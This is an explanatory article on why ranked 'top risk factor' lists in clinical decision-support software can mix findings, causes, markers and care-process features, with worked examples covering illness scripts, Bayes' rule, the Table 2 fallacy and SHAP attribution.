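# Findings, causes and context: the safety of AI systems that rank clinical risk factors

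## How do clinicians separate findings, causes and context?

Clinicians sort what they learn about a patient into findings, causes and context. A finding is a symptom, sign or test result that the illness produces, and the findings together make up the presentation. A cause is an exposure, condition or event that, if changed, would have changed whether the disease occurred. Etiology is the study of causes. Context includes facts about the person, place, time and population that make a disease more or less likely, whether or not they cause it.

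Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Many of these programs estimate a patient's risk and show a short list of "top risk factors" or "contributing factors" beside the estimate. The items are usually ranked by how much they helped the prediction, and findings, causes and context can all help. An item that did not cause the illness can therefore top the list, and a clinician who reads it as the cause may act on the wrong thing.

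### One patient's record

An invented patient, a woman of 58, comes to an emergency department nine days after a knee replacement. She is short of breath and her pulse is 112 beats a minute. She takes oestrogen tablets for menopausal symptoms. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung, usually from a leg vein, and blocked an artery there. The doctor orders a D-dimer test, which measures fragments that a clot releases into the blood as it breaks down. About 7% of the patients this department examines for a suspected embolism have one.

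Suppose that she does have a clot. The entries in her record then sort as follows.

| Entry | Category | Would the clot have formed without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | Finding | Yes. The clot produced it. |
| Pulse of 112 | Finding | Yes. The clot produced it. |
| Knee replacement nine days ago | Cause | Probably not. |
| Oestrogen tablets | Cause | Perhaps not. |
| Seven in a hundred at this department | Context | Yes. The figure describes the department's patients as a group. |
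| D-dimer test ordered | Care-process feature | Yes. The doctor's suspicion produced it. |

The entries in the right-hand column separate findings, causes and context. Surgery injures blood vessels and keeps the leg still, so blood pools in the veins, and oestrogen makes blood clot more readily. A stronger anti-clotting drug after the operation might have prevented the embolism, but slowing her pulse with a tablet tonight would not remove the clot.

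The last row belongs in a separate category, care-process features, which are recorded items that reflect what patients or staff did rather than the patient's biology. The *result* of the D-dimer test is a finding, because a clot raises it, but the *order* for the test records only that a doctor thought a clot was possible. In a hospital database, the order may predict embolism quite well, since doctors tend to order the test for people who look as if they might have one. If the department began to test everybody, the order would stop predicting embolism, even though the number of clots would stay the same.

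### The illness script

Research on how doctors think has produced a scheme similar, but not identical, to this sorting. In 1984 Feltovich and Barrows proposed that a doctor understands a case through an "illness script", a short narrative of how a disease arises and unfolds. The script has three parts. Enabling conditions are background facts about the patient, such as age, sex, medical history, medication, occupation and habits. The fault is the malfunction in the body. The consequences are the complaints, signs and symptoms that the fault causes. For the woman in the emergency department, the operation and the oestrogen are enabling conditions, the blocked artery is the fault, and the breathlessness and fast pulse are consequences.

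Feltovich and Barrows thought that a doctor builds a new script for each patient. Later researchers, including Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996) in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, thought of scripts as ready-made packages in memory, one for each disease, with blanks that the doctor fills in from the case. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes the process with a headache. A young woman comes in holding the left side of her head and says that the pain came on slowly. These cues bring the doctor's migraine script to mind, so the doctor expects the pain to throb and light to hurt her eyes, and asks about both. If the patient turns out to have a fever, the doctor also thinks of the script for brain abscess and looks for facts that distinguish the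 two conditions.

The link between the enabling conditions and the fault matters for ranked lists. Custers and colleagues say this link is psychological and probabilistic, "rather than of a medical and causal nature". A background fact belongs in the script if it makes the disease more likely. In their example, alcoholism makes pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, more likely in general, but the two may be unrelated in a particular patient. Similarly, the oestrogen tablets raise the risk of clots across many women but may have contributed nothing to this woman's clot.

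The example is a mild one, because alcohol does cause pancreatitis in many people. The definition also includes facts that don't cause disease in anyone. For their experiment, Custers and colleagues described a typical patient with kidney stones, a 47-year-old man who had received treatment for stones four years earlier. The earlier treatment didn't cause the new stone, but it makes a stone much more likely to be the right diagnosis because it identifies him as someone whose body forms them.

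Writers on the subject do not hold very firmly to the probabilistic reading. Two years later the same three researchers, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998), wrote in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* that enabling conditions "may contribute to the fault", which is causal language. A more recent teaching framework, *Thinking Slow More Quickly*, uses the term "predisposing" for factors that influence a patient's probability of disease, and *Management reasoning scripts* defines enabling conditions simply as "risk factors", which itself has several meanings. So the clinician's scheme separates findings well from everything that came before the illness, but it does not separate causes from mere context among those earlier factors.

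The script also has no natural place for care process. For the 1998 study, Custers and colleagues recorded doctors and students describing diseases and sorted each statement into one of the script's three parts. Medically relevant statements that fitted none of the parts went into a leftover category, which held remarks about a disease's expected course, diagnostic tests, frequency and treatment. In interviews of the same design, Boshuizen, Schmidt and colleagues (1995), in *Knowledge development and restructuring in the domain of medicine*, had found that about 6.5% of statements fitted none of the parts, most of them about management and treatment. The share is small, and a remark such as "you need a biopsy to be sure" is general knowledge about testing, not a record that somebody ordered a biopsy. Still, how common a disease is and what staff do about it both fell outside the script. Some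 later authors have widened it. *Expert assessment of ChatGPT's ability to generate illness scripts* lists epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment among a script's elements, and adds that no disease has a standard script.

### How much doctors use background facts

In their 1996 experiment, Custers and colleagues measured how much background facts affect a doctor's judgement. They recruited 30 sixth-year medical students and 30 family physicians in the Netherlands; the physicians had practised for nearly 12 years on average. For each of 16 diseases, the researchers wrote four versions of a short case, combining a typical or atypical background with typical or atypical symptoms. In the kidney-stone case, the patient with the atypical background was a 32-year-old woman with no history of stones. The typical symptoms were waves of unbearable pain running to the groin, with blood in the urine earlier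 that day. The atypical symptoms were a nagging ache with occasional stabs, frequent urination and a slight temperature.

Each participant saw one version of each case. The experimenter named a disease, and the case appeared on a screen one statement at a time. The participant then judged whether the patient had that disease and estimated the likelihood as a percentage. As a check, a few extra cases described a patient with a quite different illness. The rounded average estimates were as follows.

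| Background | Symptoms | Students | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 73% | 80% |
| Atypical | Typical | 62% | 60% |
| Typical | Atypical | 53% | 57% |
| Atypical | Atypical | 41% | 41% |
| Contradictory case | Contradictory case | 12% | 8% |

Averaged across the four main versions, a typical background raised the physicians' estimates by about 18 percentage points and the students' by about 12. Typical symptoms raised both groups' estimates by about 21 points. Experience therefore affected how much weight people gave to background, but not to symptoms.

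The reading times were less clear. The researchers had predicted that physicians, unlike students, would read typical background statements faster than atypical ones, but this did not happen. A further analysis suggested that physicians read typical symptoms especially fast after a typical background, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Custers and colleagues call the effects small and in need of confirmation. The percentages have a limit too, because the cases had no correct probability attached. The experiment shows how much weight people gave to background, but not whether they gave it the right amount.

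Earlier work by the same Dutch group compared diagnoses with known answers. Hobus, Schmidt and colleagues (1987), in *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses*, showed 32 brief cases to 18 experienced doctors and 17 novices. Each case had three slides, showing a portrait of the patient, the chart with previous illnesses, and the presenting complaint. The experienced doctors produced almost 50% more correct hypotheses and afterwards remembered more of the background. A 1988 study by Hobus and others, cited by Custers and colleagues, measured the effect of the background by comparing diagnoses made with it and diagnoses made from the complaint alone. The background raised accuracy by about 37% among new graduates and by about 75% among experienced family physicians.

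The interviews suggest that the graduates had already learned who gets which disease, but mentioned it mainly when the question called for it. In 1998, Custers and colleagues asked some people to describe a typical *patient* with a disease and others to describe the *clinical picture* of the same diseases. When describing a patient, trainee family physicians mentioned about 3.0 background facts per disease, more than the 2.5 that experienced physicians mentioned. When describing the clinical picture, trainees mentioned only 1.1 and experienced physicians 1.6.

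These studies may overstate how much background matters in ordinary practice, because the group chose diseases and cases in which background could help. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), an analysis of 119 primary care visits, doctors reached a correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases. But a doctor in a consultation can also see roughly how old the patient is, so these doctors probably had more information than a doctor reading the complaint on a slide.

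Background can also mislead. In *Voorkennis* ("prior knowledge"), a Dutch editorial that accompanied the 1988 study, Meijman (1988) welcomed the result as one of the first hard arguments for recording what a family doctor knows about a patient. But Meijman added that harmful effects of such knowledge were easy to imagine, and cited a small study in which two family doctors used what they knew mainly as a reason not to do something.

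### Base rates and the arithmetic of evidence

How far a fact ought to move a diagnosis has an exact answer when the numbers are available. The base rate is how common the disease is in the relevant population before anyone considers the individual's findings. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the share of people with the disease who show it, divided by the share of people without the disease who show it. Bayes' rule joins the two:

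odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. If the base rate of a disease is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of disease. If the base rate is 1%, the same finding raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, or about a 3% chance. The finding is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second the patient almost certainly does not have the disease.

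Real data on pulmonary embolism show the same pattern. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the records of 35,248 patients with suspected pulmonary embolism. The share who had one was 7% among people who came to an emergency department on their own initiative, 9% in primary care, 20% among patients whom another doctor had referred to hospital, and 24% among people already in hospital or a nursing home. Signs of a clot in the leg, such as swelling, had a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 both in the emergency departments (23.1% of patients with an embolism had them, against 7.0% of those without) and among the inpatients and nursing home residents. But 21% of the emergency patients with these signs had an embolism, compared with 49% of the inpatients and residents with them.

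The woman with the new knee has a starting probability of embolism of 7%. In the emergency data, a pulse above 100 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (42.3% of people with an embolism against 29.7% of those without), and surgery or immobilisation in the past four weeks has a ratio of about 1.6 (27.1% against 16.5%). Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if a fast pulse is no more common after surgery than otherwise, both among people with an embolism and among people without one. On that assumption, her probability rises to a little under 15%.

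The pulse and the operation enter this calculation in the same way, as multipliers of nearly the same size, even though the pulse is an effect of the clot and the operation helped to cause it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the disease, and a list that ranks items by their contribution to that probability also doesn't distinguish effects from causes.

A likelihood ratio is also a poor measure of how strongly a cause acts. In the data of Geersing and colleagues, the ratio for recent surgery or immobilisation is about 2.4 in primary care and 1.5 among inpatients and nursing home residents. Surgery could be an equally strong cause in both groups and still have a lower ratio in the second. In that group, 35% of people without an embolism had also had surgery or been immobilised, so this history does less to distinguish them from people with one. Doctors also suspect embolism partly because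 a patient has had surgery, which adds surgical patients to the comparison group and lowers the ratio further.

The source of a base rate deserves the same scrutiny. In the international study *D-Dimer Use and Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis in Emergency Units*, doctors followed similar guidelines in every country. Yet among 1,060 emergency patients with a low or moderate initial probability of embolism, the share who had one was 2.5% in the United States and 10.7% elsewhere. American doctors ordered 17 scans for each new embolism they found, while doctors in the other countries ordered 3.3. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. But a base rate used as context can also reflect the care process, because the rate among suspected patients depends on whom doctors choose to suspect. A department that investigates people on weaker evidence will have a lower rate.

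Clinicians absorb base rates without calculating them. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* notes that the scripts doctors have available depend on where they trained and which diseases were common there. This serves them well until they move to a different setting, and written rules have the same limitation. Doctors use one eight-item clinical checklist to rule out embolism without further tests. Among the patients it cleared, it missed an embolism in 1.1% of emergency patients and 6.0% of referred patients, according to Geersing and colleagues.

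### The same fact in a different role

So far the question has been what produced this clot, but the same entry can change category when the question changes. High blood pressure is the standard example. Over decades it damages artery walls and causes strokes. On the day of a stroke, blood pressure often rises because the brain and body are reacting to the injury, so a high reading on admission is at least partly a finding. A reading of 190 over 100 looks the same in the chart either way, so to tell which role it plays, a clinician needs its date, earlier readings, and a clear idea of the question.

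When Custers and colleagues coded their interviews, they classified the same fact differently depending on how the doctor described it. If a doctor said that patients with a threatened heart attack tend to have raised cholesterol, the researchers counted the cholesterol as an enabling condition. If the doctor said that raised cholesterol had led to deposits on the artery walls, they counted it as part of the fault.

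Tonight, the doctor treating the woman in the emergency department must decide whether to scan her lungs. Anything that changes the probability of a clot is useful for that decision, including her pulse and her operation. Next week, someone must decide whether she should keep taking oestrogen, and then only causes matter, because the aim is to prevent another clot. If her record says "immobile" without a date, a clinician cannot tell from that word whether immobility was a cause or an effect of the clot. It helped to cause the clot if she lay in bed for a week after the operation, but the clot caused it if she has stayed in bed since yesterday because she cannot catch her breath.

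## What does it mean to call something a risk factor?

The phrase "risk factor" has never had one agreed meaning. Investigators at the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town, first wrote of a "factor of risk" in 1961 and did not define it precisely, according to Huitfeldt (2016), in *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*

In its weakest sense, a risk factor is a predictor, meaning any variable that improves a forecast, whether or not it causes the outcome. A risk marker is a predictor that is not a cause. A causal risk factor is a predictor that is also a cause, so changing it changes the risk. A modifiable cause is a causal risk factor that someone can still change. In the record of the woman with the suspected embolism, the pulse of 112 and the order for a D-dimer test are markers. Her knee replacement nine days ago and her oestrogen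 tablets are causal risk factors, but only the tablets are still modifiable.

Finding out which sense applies can take decades of research. High-density lipoprotein cholesterol, or "good" cholesterol, predicts a lower risk of heart disease. Researchers long assumed that raising it would protect people, and companies developed and tested a class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, on that assumption, but the drugs failed. According to *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018), the field spent more than 35 years on expensive research before recognising that this cholesterol was a predictor and not a cause.

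*From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence differs for other blood tests. Low-density lipoprotein cholesterol predicts heart disease and causes it, and lowering it with drugs reduces the harm. C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, also predicts heart disease, with a risk about 33% higher for each standard deviation increase in the measured level. But people whose genes give them a higher level do not have more coronary disease (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). Genes do not depend on diet or smoking, so this comparison is a much better test of cause than the measured level, and it suggests that the protein is a marker rather than a cause. People whose genes give them more lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, do have more coronary disease, but researchers have not yet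 established that lowering it prevents heart attacks.

A variable can even be associated with higher risk in one sense of "risk factor" and lower risk in another. Huitfeldt notes that a doctor should raise the estimate of a patient's cardiac risk if the patient has had a coronary bypass operation, although the operation almost certainly lowered that risk.

People who want to make the term "risk factor" clearer disagree about how. Huitfeldt wants journal editors to ban it, so that authors have to say whether they mean a diagnostic factor, a prognostic factor, a cause or the effect of a treatment. Petroaie and colleagues reserve it for markers on the causal pathway. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, requires only that a factor come before the disorder and correlate with it. That definition allows sex and year of birth, whether or not they cause anything, but it excludes the woman's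 fast pulse, because the clot came first. A clinician who reads "risk factors" on a screen cannot tell which definition, if any, the developer had in mind.

### Prediction and explanation in medical research

Schooling and Jones trace the trouble to two kinds of study that use the same vocabulary. In a prediction study, researchers look for the set of variables that best forecasts an outcome, preferably ones that are cheap to measure, and then check the forecast in other patients. In an explanatory study, they want to know what one suspected cause does, so they must account for confounders, which are common causes of the suspected cause and the disease. Smoking stains fingers yellow and also causes lung cancer, so yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer although they do not cause it. An explanatory study of lung cancer has to remove that association, but a prediction study can use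 it.

Prediction can also miss causes. If everyone in a community has the same harmful exposure, the exposure does not distinguish those who fall ill from those who stay well, so it will not appear on any list of predictors.

Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, measured how often researchers mix the aims of prediction and causal explanation. They collected 180 observational studies, 30 each from cardiology, clinical epidemiology, neurology, general medicine, nephrology and surgery. In each field they started with the January 2018 issues of the highest-ranked journal and worked down the ranking until they had 30 studies. They then listed features specific to causal research, such as controlling for confounding, and features specific to prediction research, such as reporting how accurately a model forecasts outcomes. They counted a study with features of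 both kinds as conflated unless it pursued two separate aims and handled each correctly.

By this test, 46 of the 180 studies (26%) conflated prediction and causation.

| Main aim | Studies | Conflated | Commonest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 127 | 28 | Choosing variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome (25 studies) |
| Prediction | 47 | 18 | Reading predictors as causes (14 studies) |
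| Both | 6 | 0 | None |

Those 14 prediction studies often singled out predictors that patients could change and suggested changing them to improve the outlook. One team built a dementia risk score and reported that a higher body-mass index had "some protective effects". A reader could easily conclude that obesity is good for the brain, but the score is no evidence of that.

The 26% figure is approximate. One researcher classified the studies and consulted a second on only 15 of them. The sample came from prominent journals, where conflation seemed to be rarer, so the share across medicine may be higher. But other reviewers might see only poor statistics in some of the 46 studies. Ramspek and colleagues also accept that conflation does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. Readers make the same mistake as authors. Ramspek and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 435 people at a transfusion conference,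 in which 60% agreed with a causal reading of a model built for prediction.

Journal rules may add to the confusion. *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. Authors who may not write "cause" can still write "risk factor". Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational articles from the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* families of journals and found several ways in which authors implied causation without naming it. One article described planned caesarean section as a risk factor for a breathing problem in newborns, then added that more of these operations would inevitably mean more affected babies, which follows only if the operation causes the problem. Only three of the 58 articles that aimed to explain an outcome included a diagram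 of the assumed causes.

Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, examine a common type of paper in which researchers put many variables into one statistical model and report the "factors associated with" a disease. They invent a study of 1,200 people with diabetes in which patients on insulin are 67% more likely than others to have poorly controlled blood sugar. This is because doctors prescribe insulin to people whose diabetes is more severe or has resisted other treatment, not because insulin has harmed them.

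Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo do not call for an end to such papers. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew who would become severely ill, a table of associations was a sensible start. They ask authors to describe each result as an association "within the specified model" and to avoid "independent risk factor" and "protective". This is good advice for a journal article, but a list of five items beside a risk score seldom has room for the qualification.

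### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when every item on the list is a cause, careful wording does not stop readers from misinterpreting the coefficients in a regression, a formula that researchers often fit to predict risk. Each variable has a coefficient, which is how much the predicted risk changes when that variable changes and all the others in the formula stay the same. Epidemiology papers tend to show these coefficients together in their second table, so Westreich and Greenland (2013) called the habit of reading them all in the same way *The Table 2 Fallacy*.

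A small causal diagram shows what goes wrong. Obesity wears out knees, so it leads to knee replacements, and it also promotes clots by other routes. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
obesity   → knee replacement → embolism
obesity   → embolism
oestrogen → embolism
```

Suppose that, over some period, the risk of embolism is 1 in 1,000 for a person who is not obese, does not take oestrogen and has not had a knee replacement. Obesity by itself adds 1 in 1,000, oestrogen adds 1.5 and a knee replacement adds 10. Suppose also that 10% of obese people have the operation, against 2% of everyone else, and that oestrogen use is unrelated to both. A regression on all three variables then gives these added risks as its coefficients, so obesity ranks last.

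But the regression compares obese people with others who match them on whether they had the operation, so it leaves out the clots that obesity causes by leading people to have surgery. In every 1,000 obese people, obesity causes 80 more to have a knee replacement, and at an extra risk of 10 in 1,000 those operations produce 0.8 additional embolisms. The total effect of obesity is therefore 1.8 per 1,000, which puts it above oestrogen. The coefficient of 1 is only its direct effect, the part that does not pass through surgery. The coefficient for the operation is a total effect, so ranking the two compares a direct effect with a total one.

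Westreich and Greenland give an example in which age and smoking both affect a person's chance of HIV infection, age also affects smoking, and all three affect the risk of stroke. In a regression on all three variables, the coefficient for HIV represents the total effect of HIV on stroke risk. The coefficient for smoking leaves out smoking's effect through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out age's effects through smoking and HIV.

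An unmeasured cause adds to the problem. Suppose long-term stress makes people smoke and also raises their risk of stroke, but nobody recorded it. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. The smoking coefficient is wrong because it includes some of the harm done by stress. The age coefficient is also wrong, because comparing people of different ages who smoke the same amount also compares people under different amounts of stress. Among people who smoke equally, those at an age when people smoke less are more likely to have had some other reason to smoke, such as stress.

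The remedy is to fit a separate regression for each cause. In the stroke example, researchers would estimate the effect of HIV adjusting for smoking and age, the effect of smoking adjusting for age but not HIV, and the effect of age without adjusting for either. According to DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of lecture notes, one regression can usually estimate at most one total effect. Separate regressions would allow a fair ranking only if the diagram is right and researchers have measured the confounders. Direct effects are also useful, and Westreich and Greenland do not object to publishing them with a clear label.

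Prediction models normally come without such a diagram. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) discuss a model that predicts clots in people with cancer. Its developers began with 20 candidate variables and used an automatic procedure that kept only tumour site and the level of D-dimer, the clot fragment that the emergency doctor wanted to measure. The final model thus includes a marker of clotting but not chemotherapy, which raises the risk of clots. Arnold and colleagues advise against ranking the contributions of predictors in general, because the size and even the sign of each contribution depend on which other predictors are in the model.

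The warning also applies to feature attribution, the numbers that software commonly uses to rank its inputs. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated a model for kidney disease with four inputs. An insulin prescription ranked first although it had no causal effect, and smoking ranked last although it was a cause.

### Why true causes have no single order

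Suppose that researchers have avoided all these errors and know the total effect of every cause. They still have to decide what "most important" means. One common measure is the relative risk, the risk among people with a factor divided by the risk among people without it. Another is the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred if nobody had had the factor. Levin proposed a formula for it in 1953 that needs only the relative risk, RR, and the proportion of the population with the factor, p:

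attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If the risk without the factor is 1 unit, the risk with it is RR units, and the average over the whole population is 1 + p(RR − 1). The excess due to the factor is p(RR − 1), and dividing it by the average gives the formula for the fraction.

The table compares three invented factors. A is a rare, powerful cause, B is a common, weak cause, and C is a marker that accompanies another cause nobody has measured. The figures in the last column are based on 1,000 cases of the disease and complete removal of the factor.

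| Factor | Role | People who have it | Relative risk | Attributable fraction by the formula | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cause | 1% | 10 | 8% | 83 |
| B | Cause | 40% | 2 | 29% | 286 |
| C | Marker | 20% | 5 | 44% | 0 |

A ranks first by relative risk, C by attributable fraction and B by disease prevented. The formula for the attributable fraction does not apply to C, so C's first place on that measure does not contradict the ranking by disease prevented. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* defines the attributable fraction on the assumption that the exposure is causal, and cautions that Levin's formula is sure to hold only where there is no confounding. The relative risk of 5 compares people who differ in the unmeasured cause as well as in C. If we could compare the same people with and without C, the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero.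 Schooling and Jones therefore advise against calculating attributable fractions for the variables in a prediction model.

Even without C, A and B have no fixed order. B accounts for more disease in the population, so a health department would do more good by removing it. But A accounts for nine-tenths of the risk in a person who has it, compared with half for B, so a doctor treating someone with both would address A first. The order also depends on the place. In a town where 10% of people had A, its attributable fraction would be 47%, well above B's, although A would be no more dangerous to anyone who had it.

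A single case of a disease can have several causes, so the shares of cases due to each cause need not add up to 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some of the cancers needed both causes and are counted in both shares. When the percentages beside a list of factors add up to 100, they are not, except by coincidence, the shares of disease that each factor caused.

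The same reasoning explains why the strength of a cause depends on its surroundings. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which certain chickens develop when they eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain develops yellow shanks, so the farmer thinks the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white. Only the birds fed yellow corn develop the trait, so this farmer thinks diet causes it. A computer ranking the factors from each farm's records would put genes first on one farm and corn first on the other, even though the biology is identical.

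### When a marker belongs at the top

A marker can be the right thing to rank when the goal is to find people at high risk. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the invented example come from a population of 100,000, and a clinic can offer an early test to everyone with one of the three factors. Testing everyone with B would find 571 cases with 40,000 tests, testing everyone with C would find 556 with 20,000, and testing everyone with A would find 92 with 1,000. Choosing A would find the most cases per test but only a small part of the total. A clinic that could run 20,000 tests would choose C, even though C causes nothing.

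A marker can be useful because it identifies people who stand to gain more than usual from a treatment that already works, which Petroaie and colleagues call the triage route to usefulness. C-reactive protein can help select people for statins, which lower low-density lipoprotein cholesterol, even though the protein itself appears to be harmless to the heart. Age and sex are useful in the same way, even though nobody can change them.

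Markers need checking when they are used in a new place. A marker predicts disease only because it is associated with a cause, and that association may be weaker in another population. Schooling and Jones give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches and became inaccurate, possibly because the relation between searches and illness had changed.

The order of predictors is a poor guide to what to change. It can put a marker first, as with C, and a worthwhile target near the bottom. Petroaie and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 long-term studies in which adding body-mass index or waist size to the conventional risk factors barely improved the prediction of cardiovascular disease. Doctors still have good reason to treat obesity. Obesity does some of its harm through blood pressure and diabetes, which the prediction already includes, so a measure of obesity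 adds little new information about who will fall ill.

The other way a risk factor can be useful is what Petroaie and colleagues call the target route, which requires evidence that changing the factor changes the outcome. Doctors often need both predictive and causal evidence for the same patient. For example, calcium in the coronary arteries strongly predicts heart disease because it is part of the diseased artery wall. Finding it on a scan can justify starting a statin, but the statin is meant to lower the patient's cholesterol, and a doctor would not judge the treatment by whether the calcium went away.

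## How does software produce a ranked list of factors?

To tell whether a ranked list shows markers or causes, a clinician has to know what number the software sorted. Developers commonly produce these lists in four ways. They can sort the coefficients of a regression, measure how much worse a model predicts after they scramble one input, divide a single prediction among the inputs, or ask a language model to name the main factors. The first three methods measure an input's role in a model's predictions, while a language model's list comes with no measurement.

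### Coefficients and scrambled columns

Apart from the Table 2 fallacy, sorting a regression's coefficients can mislead because their size depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the logarithm of the odds for each heartbeat per minute and 0.5 for recent surgery. Surgery has the larger coefficient, but the woman with the new knee has a pulse of 112, which is 32 beats above a typical 80, and those extra beats add 0.64, more than the surgery does. Developers often rescale the inputs to a common spread to remove the effect of units, but the order then depends on how much each input varies in their data. Many machine-learning models have no such coefficients.

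Permutation importance works with any model. The analyst measures how well the model predicts in a group of patients, shuffles one input's values among those patients, and measures again. The fall in performance is that input's importance. The analyst repeats this for every input and ranks the inputs by importance.

The resulting ranking applies to the whole group, not to any one patient. It can understate the importance of two inputs that carry the same information, because when the analyst shuffles one, the model can still use the other. Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has smoked for 40 years, so part of the measured importance comes from how the model behaves on these cases.

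### Shapley values

SHAP, the most used method of feature attribution, starts from a problem in game theory that Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953: how to divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payment is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The credit for input i is

```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
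     S
```

Here n is the number of inputs and S is any set of inputs that does not contain i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that prediction when i is also known.

The fraction in the first bracket is a weight. If the n inputs are revealed one at a time, there are n! possible orders. The inputs in S can come before i in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining inputs can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. The fraction is therefore the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. This makes φᵢ the average change in the prediction when i is revealed, taken over all orders.

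The credits add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. They therefore depend on which patients the average includes, and a cause shared by every patient in the data receives no credit. With 50 inputs, the exact sum for each input covers more than 500 trillion sets of inputs, so for most models software estimates it from a sample. To rank inputs for a whole group, analysts usually average the size of each input's credit across patients, ignoring its sign.

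### A cause and a marker that always match

The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S), because a model needs a value for every input, including the unknown ones. An invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose every patient who has a knee replacement also gets an appointment at the knee clinic, and nobody else does. Let X1 be 1 for patients who had the operation and X2 be 1 for patients with the appointment. Of the two, only the operation causes clots. The two columns are identical, so a model could learn from either, and this one uses only X2. It predicts 11 embolisms per 1,000 patients with an appointment and 1 per 1,000 patients without. Half the patients have an appointment, so the average prediction is 6 per 1,000. The woman's prediction is 11, which leaves a difference of 5 per 1,000 to divide between the two inputs.

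The interventional version of SHAP, also called the marginal version, fills in an unknown input with values drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs. If only the operation is known, half of the drawn values include an appointment, so the expected prediction stays at 6. If only the appointment is known, the expected prediction rises to 11. Whichever input is known first, the operation adds nothing and the appointment adds 5.

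The conditional version fills in unknown inputs only with values that occur together with the known ones. Once the operation is known, the appointment is known too, so the expected prediction is 11. Whichever input comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 2.5.

| Version | Credit to the operation (X1) | Credit to the appointment (X2) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 5 |
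| Conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the clinic cancelled the appointment, the woman's predicted risk of a clot would fall from 11 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000, but her actual risk would not change. Neither row shows this, and neither does permutation importance. It would rank the appointment first and give the operation a score of zero, because the model does not use the operation column.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) worked through a case of the same form and favoured the interventional version, arguing that an input the model does not use should get no credit. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. By intervening, they mean changing the number, not the person, so the term "interventional" in a software manual does not imply that treating a factor would change a patient's risk.

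In *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, Liu and Ungar (2021) use blood pressure, which has an upper (systolic) and a lower (diastolic) reading, to illustrate a drawback of each version. If a model uses only the systolic reading, the conditional version still gives credit to the diastolic one. The interventional version avoids this, but it changes one reading while holding the other fixed, whereas blood pressure drugs generally change both.

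Liu and Ungar also found that correlated inputs can lower each other's rank. In a model of survival built on a US health survey, the systolic reading, the diastolic reading and the difference between them all ranked below a poverty index. When the researchers combined the three into one input, blood pressure ranked behind only age and sex. An important factor can look minor when a database stores it in several columns.

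Some methods do not rank factors. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, look for a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are. In the knee example, that set would contain only the appointment.

### Adding a causal diagram

Some variants of SHAP use knowledge about the world outside the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) fills in the unknown inputs with the values they would take if someone set the known inputs in real life. This requires a diagram of which inputs cause which.

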